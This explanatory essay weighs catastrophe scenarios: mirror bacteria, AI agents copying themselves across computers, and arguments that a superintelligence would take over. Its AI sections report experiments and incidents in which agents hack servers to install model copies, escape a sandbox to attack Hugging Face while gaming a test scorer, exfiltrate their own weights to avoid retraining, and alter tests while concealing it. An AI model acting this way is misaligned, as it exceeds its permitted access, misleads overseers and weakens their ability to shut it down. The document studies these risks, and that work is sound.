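Mirror bacteria would spread in the wild if their replacement number, R, were above one. A bacterium reproduces by splitting in two, so R is twice the chance that a new cell survives long enough to split again. In a stable population of ordinary bacteria, that chance is one half and R is one. If mirror cells escaped most of their enemies and nine in ten survived to divide, R would be 1.8 and they would spread. If so many starved that only four in ten survived, R would be 0.8 and they would die out. Mirror bacteria would escape many of their enemies but also lose much of their food, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

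Critics have therefore questioned whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts, including two of the 38 signatories. The notes, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), record uncertainty about how well mirror bacteria could grow inside a host whose nutrients mostly have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues had already written that many bacteria, including the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, grow robustly in the laboratory on only achiral nutrients, which have no handedness. They added that many natural environments, including the inside of potential hosts, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow.

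This is evidence against the claim that mirror bacteria would starve, but it doesn't show that they would outcompete ordinary bacteria, which could eat the achiral food in the same soil and everything else as well. The British experts added that even a little growth inside a host could be harmful, and that mirror bacteria might evolve to use nutrients of the opposite handedness.

The food objection is weakest against a mirror microbe that photosynthesises, because it could live on light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, none of which has the wrong handedness. The British experts thought such a microbe was arguably the most serious threat.

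Freitas's heat limit on grey goo is little reassurance about mirror bacteria, because an infection can kill an animal many times heavier than the bacteria inside it.

### Finding them and getting rid of them

Mirror bacteria might first show up as unexplained disease, whereas fast-growing grey goo would show up as a hot spot in a forest. The British experts said that current monitoring for biological threats could not detect mirror life, because it detects only molecules of natural handedness. Researchers could develop new tests using only mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues suggested research on detection that would not involve building a mirror cell.

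Doctors would have some treatments. The British experts thought certain existing antibiotics could eliminate an infection. WHO cautioned that only a few antibiotics are achiral or come as a mixture of both mirror-image forms, and that bacteria might become resistant to them. Chemists could make mirror versions of other antibiotics, but the Straits Times commentary warned that these drugs would work much less well without an adequate immune response. No vaccine would exist at the start. Researchers could probably develop one, but would face the usual difficulties of making and distributing it in time.

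Treating patients would not remove the bacteria from the environment. With an R of 1.8, defenders would have to prevent about 44 per cent of the divisions that would otherwise succeed. They would have to keep doing this across soils, rivers and wild animals, not just in a hospital, where it might be manageable. The technical report discusses releasing mirror viruses that prey on the bacteria. According to a passage that Hanks quotes in The Debrief, these might reduce the bacteria's peak numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the large, irreversible harms.

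Designers could try to prevent an escape by making the bacteria depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, the same safeguard that Bostrom mentioned for nanomachines. Adamala and colleagues argued that evolution or human error could defeat it. Several such dependencies would make escape less likely but not impossible. Other people could also copy the work and leave out the safeguards. For these reasons the group opposed creating any mirror bacterium, even one that could not survive outside the laboratory.

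### Doubts about the evidence

The British experts also questioned how much disease mirror bacteria would cause. Many harmful bacteria do their damage by invading the host's cells, which requires their molecules to fit the host's. A mirror bacterium might evade the immune system and still be poor at causing disease, and the experts said that nobody knows how the two effects would balance. According to the *Science* article, bacteria multiplying unchecked in internal tissues would probably cause harm even without invading cells. But this answers the objection only if the immune system fails badly, because a slow or weak response might still keep the growth in check.

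At a US National Academies workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington said opinions still varied widely on how an immune system would respond to mirror bacteria. Other speakers suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in small laboratory-grown tissues. Such tests could narrow the disagreement, though they would not show how a whole mirror cell behaves in a pond. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records these as the views of individual speakers, which the academies did not endorse.

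Two speakers objected that survivorship bias may make a new organism look hardier than it would be. Biologists study organisms that exist, whereas the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. The objection has some force, since a mirror *E. coli* would copy a successful design, but one that succeeded on ordinary, non-mirror food.

The signatories called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and asked for evidence against it. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, as reported in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. Another, the plant scientist Jonathan Jones, thought something bad was unlikely to happen but that the consequences would be "really awful", according to Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*.

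Only releasing a mirror bacterium would settle how dangerous it is, and nobody should run that experiment. The case for a halt therefore depends on comparing an uncertain but possibly enormous harm with what people would give up by never building one.

### What a halt would cost

The main practical use for mirror bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules. The British experts noted that chemists can't yet make some promising mirror drugs in large quantities, and that this is a key reason for wanting mirror organisms. WHO and the signatories replied that better chemical methods could solve this problem. If they are right, a halt limited to mirror cells would do very little harm to medicine.

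Restrictions on mirror molecules would hinder more useful research. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA that anyone may make, so that nobody could assemble a complete mirror genome but research on short strands could continue. They acknowledged that this would affect work on storing data in long mirror DNA, which is very durable, and warned that stopping all research on mirror life would leave Britain less able to manage the risks. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on most mirror-molecule research, though they would prevent the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The two groups largely agree on which research to protect, but it is hard to decide how early to stop work that leads towards mirror life.

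Another objection is that the warning distracts from existing dangers. According to the campaign group GMWatch, several scientists and doctors argued that experiments making viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic now. That may be the more urgent problem, but governments can restrict both kinds of research, and the United States did so in a single policy in 2026.

### How long there is to decide

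Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to build mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away. Hunt reported that even a ten-year schedule would take a coordinated effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports researchers' estimate that the work would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. The British experts broadly agreed on "at least decades", but could not rule out a breakthrough. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of ten to fifty years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

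Earlier in 2026, University of Minnesota researchers reported assembling a cell-like system from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times commentary describes this work but stresses that the system is neither mirror life nor properly alive. It also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

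### What people have agreed, and what is binding

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for such work. Scientists have discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, at the University of Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore.

In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in *Mirror Life*. It recommended a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium, though neither recommendation is binding.

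The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take such funding must also report any dangerous gain-of-function work that other funders support. Federal agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to institutions.

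The rule has large gaps, and no global prohibition exists. The US government acknowledged that it would need further legislation to stop research by all American organisations, whoever funds it. Design work done purely on computers remains legal in most cases. The rule mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, which does not define how close to a complete cell a laboratory may come. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, but there is no consensus.

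Even so, this is close to the relinquishment that Joy called for in 2000, and it began with some of the people best placed to build the replicator. Their choice was easier than the one Joy described, because most of the profit is in mirror molecules, which researchers can keep making. A mirror cell would also, for now, be expensive and extremely difficult to build. The UN's advisers expect further progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. A funding ban will not stop someone who can pay for the work privately.

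## AI programs that copy themselves across computers

A mirror bacterium would have to build each copy of itself out of food. An AI program would have an easier time, because any computer can duplicate a file exactly. Its difficulty would be finding somewhere to run. Capable AI models need expensive processors that belong to other people, so a model that spread by itself would have to rent those machines or break into them. Rogue replication means that AI agents copy themselves onto computers that nobody authorised them to use, and continue to run there. (An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer.)

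In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). These agents obtain money or computers and use them to run copies of themselves, and the copies then do the same. Anyone who wants to stop them must disable every copy rather than switch off a single machine.

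An AI program copying itself across stolen computers would be a loss of control, but not yet an existential catastrophe. If the copies did nothing else, they would mainly cost the computers' owners money. To end civilisation, they would have to do more, such as wreck electricity grids or seize power. Replication matters because it would take away the usual remedy for a misaligned program, which is to turn it off.

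### Tests of the separate skills

Researchers first tested parts of the task. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four skills: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, setting the model up on a new computer, and staying there. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families.

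The scoring was generous because the model needed only one success in ten tries. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. RepliBench also scored each skill separately, which is easier than performing them all in sequence. If four steps each work half the time, all four will work in a row only about 6 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, could copy itself. It succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer, so it did not have to break in.

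The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked these abilities over a longer period, and the success rate it measured rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models have improved quickly at the component skills, but these results don't show whether any model could combine them.

### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, combined the steps in an experiment published in May 2026. In each run, they placed an agent on one computer and a deliberately vulnerable web server on another. They instructed the agent to break into the server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software the copy needed to act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions, even if it did not copy itself again.

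The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Some models refused to take part in many runs, and Palisade left those runs out of its headline figures. The table gives the results with and without the refusals.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
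|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open-weight | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
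| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

Most of the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months came from Claude getting better at moving and installing a very large piece of software, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and got the copy working in 29. The servers were too easy to break into for these results to show whether Claude also became better at hacking.

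Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate would not carry over to the next generation either. It was installing Qwen3.5-122B, which would make the next attempt and which succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. Among models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B did best, succeeding in 33 per cent of runs. That figure comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent.

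Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers saved the state of a computer on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then directed the copy at a new target with a different weakness. The copy succeeded in 9 per cent of runs. At the next stage the rate was 6 per cent, excluding refusals.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed a third in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test. They reported one such chain, which shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it would.

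### How fast copies could multiply

The chain took about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy made another in that time, nobody removed any, and suitable computers never ran out, the population would double every 54 minutes. After twenty doublings, which would take 18 hours, one copy would have become about a million.

Failed attempts slow growth. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds with probability p, the population grows by a factor of 1 + p every 54 minutes on average.

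| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts per new copy | Time from one copy to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 18 hours |
| 81% | 1.2 | 21 hours |
| 33% | 3 | 44 hours |
| 6% | 17 | 9 days |

Even a 6 per cent success rate gives rapid growth if nobody interferes. If defenders remove copies, growth again depends on the replacement number, R. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts, or some 15 hours, to replace itself. If defenders usually remove copies sooner than that, R is below one and the line dies out.

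Defenders of ordinary company networks are much slower. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time a copy could make about 267 attempts. If 6 per cent succeeded, it would leave 16 successors, so R would be 16. To stop the growth, defenders would have to prevent 15 of every 16 copies that would otherwise succeed. A low success rate therefore gives little protection if there are plenty of targets.

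Each copy needs a computer with a suitable processor. These computers are the limiting resource, and there may not be many to target. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-centre processor that costs one to two dollars an hour to rent. Qwen3.5-122B needed two processors of a more powerful type, which cost five to eight dollars an hour for the pair. A million copies of the smaller model would use computing power worth one to two million dollars an hour. Agents that hijacked the machines would not pay for it, but the owners would have a strong reason to find out what was using their machines.

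### What the experiment left out

Palisade built its targets to be easy. Each had one known type of weakness and none of the defences that companies normally install. Each also stored the password that the agent needed to take over the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. Nobody was trying to detect or remove the agent.

The researchers also told the agent which computer to attack. In the real world, it would first have to find vulnerable, internet-connected machines with the right processors. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few internet-facing servers have such processors today, and think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

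They expect the obstacle to shrink as more companies install these processors and capable models get smaller. The two smaller Qwen models that succeeded are already no larger than what the research group Epoch AI considers suitable for a high-end home computer. If models like these ran well on gaming machines, far more computers could host them.

Defenders may or may not notice an AI copying itself. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, and anyone who looks should be able to see a transfer that large and the hours of heavy computing that follow. But companies that work with AI move files of this size every day, and the copies in Palisade's tests varied in transfer method and settings, so defenders could not rely on a single pattern to detect them.

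### Whether an AI would copy itself unasked

In every run, the agent copied a model because the researchers had told it to. A criminal or a government could give the same instruction. Programs that spread by themselves are an old form of malware, but an AI version could look for new weaknesses as it spread instead of relying on the few its author had programmed it to exploit. Each open-weight model that succeeded in the experiment is already free to download, so it is too late for the kind of restraint that biologists have shown over mirror bacteria. Anyone with the necessary skill can also train away these models' tendency to refuse. Even without such training, refusals were inconsistent, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing in 62 per cent of runs at the first stage, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third.

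It is less clear whether an AI would copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues list several experiments in which models tried. In one, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a computer cluster. In another, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group.

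Researchers had set up both situations to bring out the behaviour. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the models it tested became much more capable of it. One theory is that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, but current models do not seem to act on it consistently.

### The Hugging Face incident

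In July 2026, AI agents spread into other people's computers without permission. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, and had switched off some usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

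OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others and recruited volunteers. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, although their written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as outside their task.

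The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, they were cheating on the test and showed no sign of trying to escape from OpenAI for its own sake.

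The incident was not rogue replication. In OpenAI's narrative of the attack, the agents took passwords, private code and some data, and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, but no model copied its own weights anywhere. The phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" in Hugging Face's description of the attack, which Willison quotes on his blog, refers to the channel the agents used to send instructions to the machines they had taken over, not to the models themselves.

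OpenAI had launched all the agents, and more joined the message board as it launched new batches. The agents spread messages to one another but did not copy themselves. Some even volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. This cooperation was impressive, but it was close to the opposite of an agent trying to keep itself running.

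OpenAI could shut the models down centrally because they had not copied themselves elsewhere. It reported that all work with the internal model family had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that it had missed on its own computers. Finding copies spread across other people's computers would be much harder.

The delay before the shutdown is also worrying. A security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and staff linked it to the tests but decided there was no need to stop them. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. A program copying itself at the speed of the Palisade chain could complete 240 rounds of copying in nine days.

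OpenAI has since tightened its network controls and expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, the software and instructions it uses for its commercial coding agent cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. These are the company's own figures. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of the behaviour came from careless instructions.

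Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a more alarming lesson in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. These agents would not have to find processors, because they would be using the company's. But they would depend on that one company, which could turn everything off if it discovered them.

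### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei discussed the incident in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), arguing that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. According to passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he feared that agents like these might be only six to twelve months away from being able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

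Amodei used the warning to argue that the whole industry should slow down. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei proposed a three-part plan, and that Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace should slow.

A cyberattack that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be one of the costliest ever, but it would not end civilisation, because the loss would be less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. An attack that cut off electricity, water and banking for months might come closer. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) lists all three among the possible targets.

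*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that many security experts doubted a takeover of the internet was feasible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ETV Bharat that the agents had done what they were trained to do in a test environment with extremely lax security.

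This explains well how the agents got out, but it is less reassuring about the future because other companies have made similar mistakes. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) says that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during testing, and that Meta reported a similar case in August. Better containment would help, but it would have to work at every company that trains a capable model.

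Misra's second objection, in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, was that the internet consists of many networks, with equipment from different manufacturers running different operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". An attack that works on one kind of device will fail on others. That makes a takeover of the entire internet hard to believe, although a capable swarm could look for a separate weakness in each system. Partial failures can also be severe. In 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Moshe Vardi, of Rice University, told CBS News that an attack would not have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

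John Thickstun, of Cornell University, argued that a takeover would need an enormous amount of computing power, and that agents would need human help to get much more of it. His argument is strong against a swarm in which every hijacked machine runs its own copy of the model, but weaker against a botnet like the one at Hugging Face, where each machine needed only a small control program and the models ran elsewhere. Such a botnet could grow very large without a powerful processor in every computer, but it would stop receiving new instructions once people found and shut down the models that directed it.

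To avoid this weakness, agents would need a few large sites outside their maker's control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, suggested to ETV Bharat that an AI system could approach a cloud company and find a way to run on its machines. The system would need money, an account, and weights it had copied out, and the cloud company could still cut it off. The agents would be hardest to stop if they had many such hosts in different countries and the skill to replace any they lost.

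AI programs that copy themselves across computers would depend on people in a way that bacteria do not. They need electricity, working networks and processors that only a few factories can make. If nobody maintained these, the programs would stop running. Turning off enough of the world's computers to remove them would do great harm, but survivors would have a way to recover, unless the programs had first gained the means to prevent it.

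### Replication in the companies' safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as a warning sign that required stronger safeguards, but according to Air and colleagues, both have since reduced its role. Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could replicate by itself would have triggered stricter protections called ASL-3. The second version, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those protections, and the third, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer affects whether a model can be released.

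There is a reasonable case for these changes. Copying does little harm by itself, and a model that could sustain itself against determined defenders would need other dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, that a company can test for directly. A threshold based on copying alone might also be too low. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself onto an undefended server, but few people would call it a threat to civilisation.

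However, Anthropic removed the threshold in the same year that it released Opus 4.6, which scored 81 per cent on Palisade's test, up from 16 per cent for Opus 4.5. Testing only for hacking ability would have missed most of that improvement, because the earlier models were already breaking into the servers. Air and colleagues still regard self-replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI, because switching off one computer doesn't stop an AI that has copied itself to others.

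A threshold can't help with open-weight models, because no company can recall them. It would matter most for the strongest models, whose weights remain on a few companies' servers. Those models can't replicate unless their weights are copied off those servers, so a company that found a model capable of surviving on other computers would have good reason to guard the weights more closely, even if the model had never tried to copy itself.

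## Takeover by a superintelligence

A program that copied itself across other people's computers would still need people to generate electricity and make processors, but a superintelligence might learn to do this without people. Some writers argue that it would seize control of the world in pursuit of a goal its makers never meant to give it, and that nobody would survive.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he described tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design would show "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took it furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence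 with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Lawfare, 2025).

The argument has six steps:

1. People can build a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Training does not fix what the system ends up pursuing.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
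4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humans would die, either as a side effect or because they were in the way.
6. People would get no second attempt.

If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each step. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be about 1.6 per cent, which is still a high risk of everyone dying. An objection can therefore undermine the book's certainty and still leave a serious danger.

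Kraus thinks the book fails to settle how hard it is to make a superintelligence pursue what people want, whether a misaligned one would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims, whereas Yudkowsky has called extinction the obvious result.

### Building one

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when a superintelligence will arrive. They point out that some companies are openly trying to build one and expect to profit, and that AI systems could speed up the work by doing AI research themselves. No known law of physics prevents computers from becoming more intelligent than humans, and people also once thought aeroplanes and nuclear weapons were unattainable.

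Physics also permits many things that nobody knows how to make, so the argument depends on how far present methods can go. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and understand too little about the physical world. If he is right, somebody might still build a superintelligence another way, but the book's claims about how training goes wrong might not apply to it.

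The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI progress can't continue at its current pace indefinitely, but that there is no real evidence it will slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This makes the first step, building a superintelligence, plausible but not certain, because four more years of progress might not be enough.

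### What training produces

Engineers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". Nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. People who liked sugar found more energy-rich food and had more surviving children, so evolution produced a taste for sweetness. It did not produce a desire for calories as such, and once people had enough control over their food, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, training rewards helpful behaviour, but it may leave a system with an inner preference that leads to helpfulness only in the training environment.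 With more power, the system might satisfy that preference in a way that has nothing to do with helping anyone.

Researchers have seen small versions of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes an agent that its trainers rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The trainers had rewarded the wrong thing. Sometimes the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something else that merely goes along with it. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

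Thorstad accepts these cases but doubts that we can infer much about catastrophe from them. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed everything else. The agents with the buckets and keys were very simple, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people value and seldom take instructions so literally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a machine that gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

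But a model can give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents on the message board joined an attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares cited users' reports of a model that altered the tests for its code, admitted the mistake, and then did it again and concealed it. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* reports that after Owain Evans and his team gave a language model some narrow training, it began praising dictators and offering malicious advice.

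These results support the claim that training does not reliably control what a system pursues, but they are much weaker evidence that training will produce a system willing to sacrifice humanity. An agent that cheats on a test has put its score above its instructions, but nobody has shown that it would let humanity die for a higher score.

The likelihood of the worse outcome depends on how hard alignment is, that is, getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with three difficult kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond, and a computer's defences must hold against an opponent looking for a single flaw. Kraus replies that other comparisons are more encouraging. Evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the result and change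 course, but AI companies can do all three.

AI may also help engineers with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any system clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too bold, since a system might be good enough to offer useful ideas and still be safe to work with. People regularly check proofs they could not have found, but a method for aligning a superintelligence would be harder to check than a proof if its faults appeared only once the system was powerful.

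### Reasons to gain resources and stay switched on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Omohundro's example, in a 2008 talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. He compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

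Modest goals do not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep recounting them and building better instruments to check the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Unless using more resources counts against its goals, it has no reason to stop.

LeCun objects that people want survival and dominance because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that a machine would have such drives only if somebody built them in. This is a good reply to films about robots that resent their masters, but Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because that would stop it playing chess, not because it has an urge to live. Bostrom made the same point with tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but people with all sorts of plans do it because not filing would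 get in their way.

LeCun's objection is stronger if people build systems without long-term goals. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Perhaps it could, but companies are training agents to complete long tasks because customers will pay for such agents.

Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that many intelligent agents would seek power so single-mindedly that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom relied on the possibility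 that a machine's final goals are both stable and overwhelming, which is weaker than showing that they would be.

Gallow tested the claim mathematically. Because nobody knows what a superintelligent agent would want, he treated its desires as a random draw from all possible desires and worked out which choices would then be more likely than chance. He found that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and choose options that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, gaining resources or improving its own intelligence.

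A simple case illustrates the bias towards options that leave more choices for later. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose among nine. If the agent's desires are random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door nine times in ten. Being switched off is often like taking the first door. But Gallow stresses that having more choices is different from having more power. An agent whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to accumulate resources.

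Even the claim that a superintelligence would tend to keep its goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, partly defends the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He agrees that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants, but argues that the prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was. The milk example no longer applies then, because the detour would be minor and the gain enormous.

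This makes the third step depend on the fourth. An agent that would like more power still has good reason to cooperate if it expects to lose a fight and be retrained or deleted afterwards, but much less reason if it is confident of winning.

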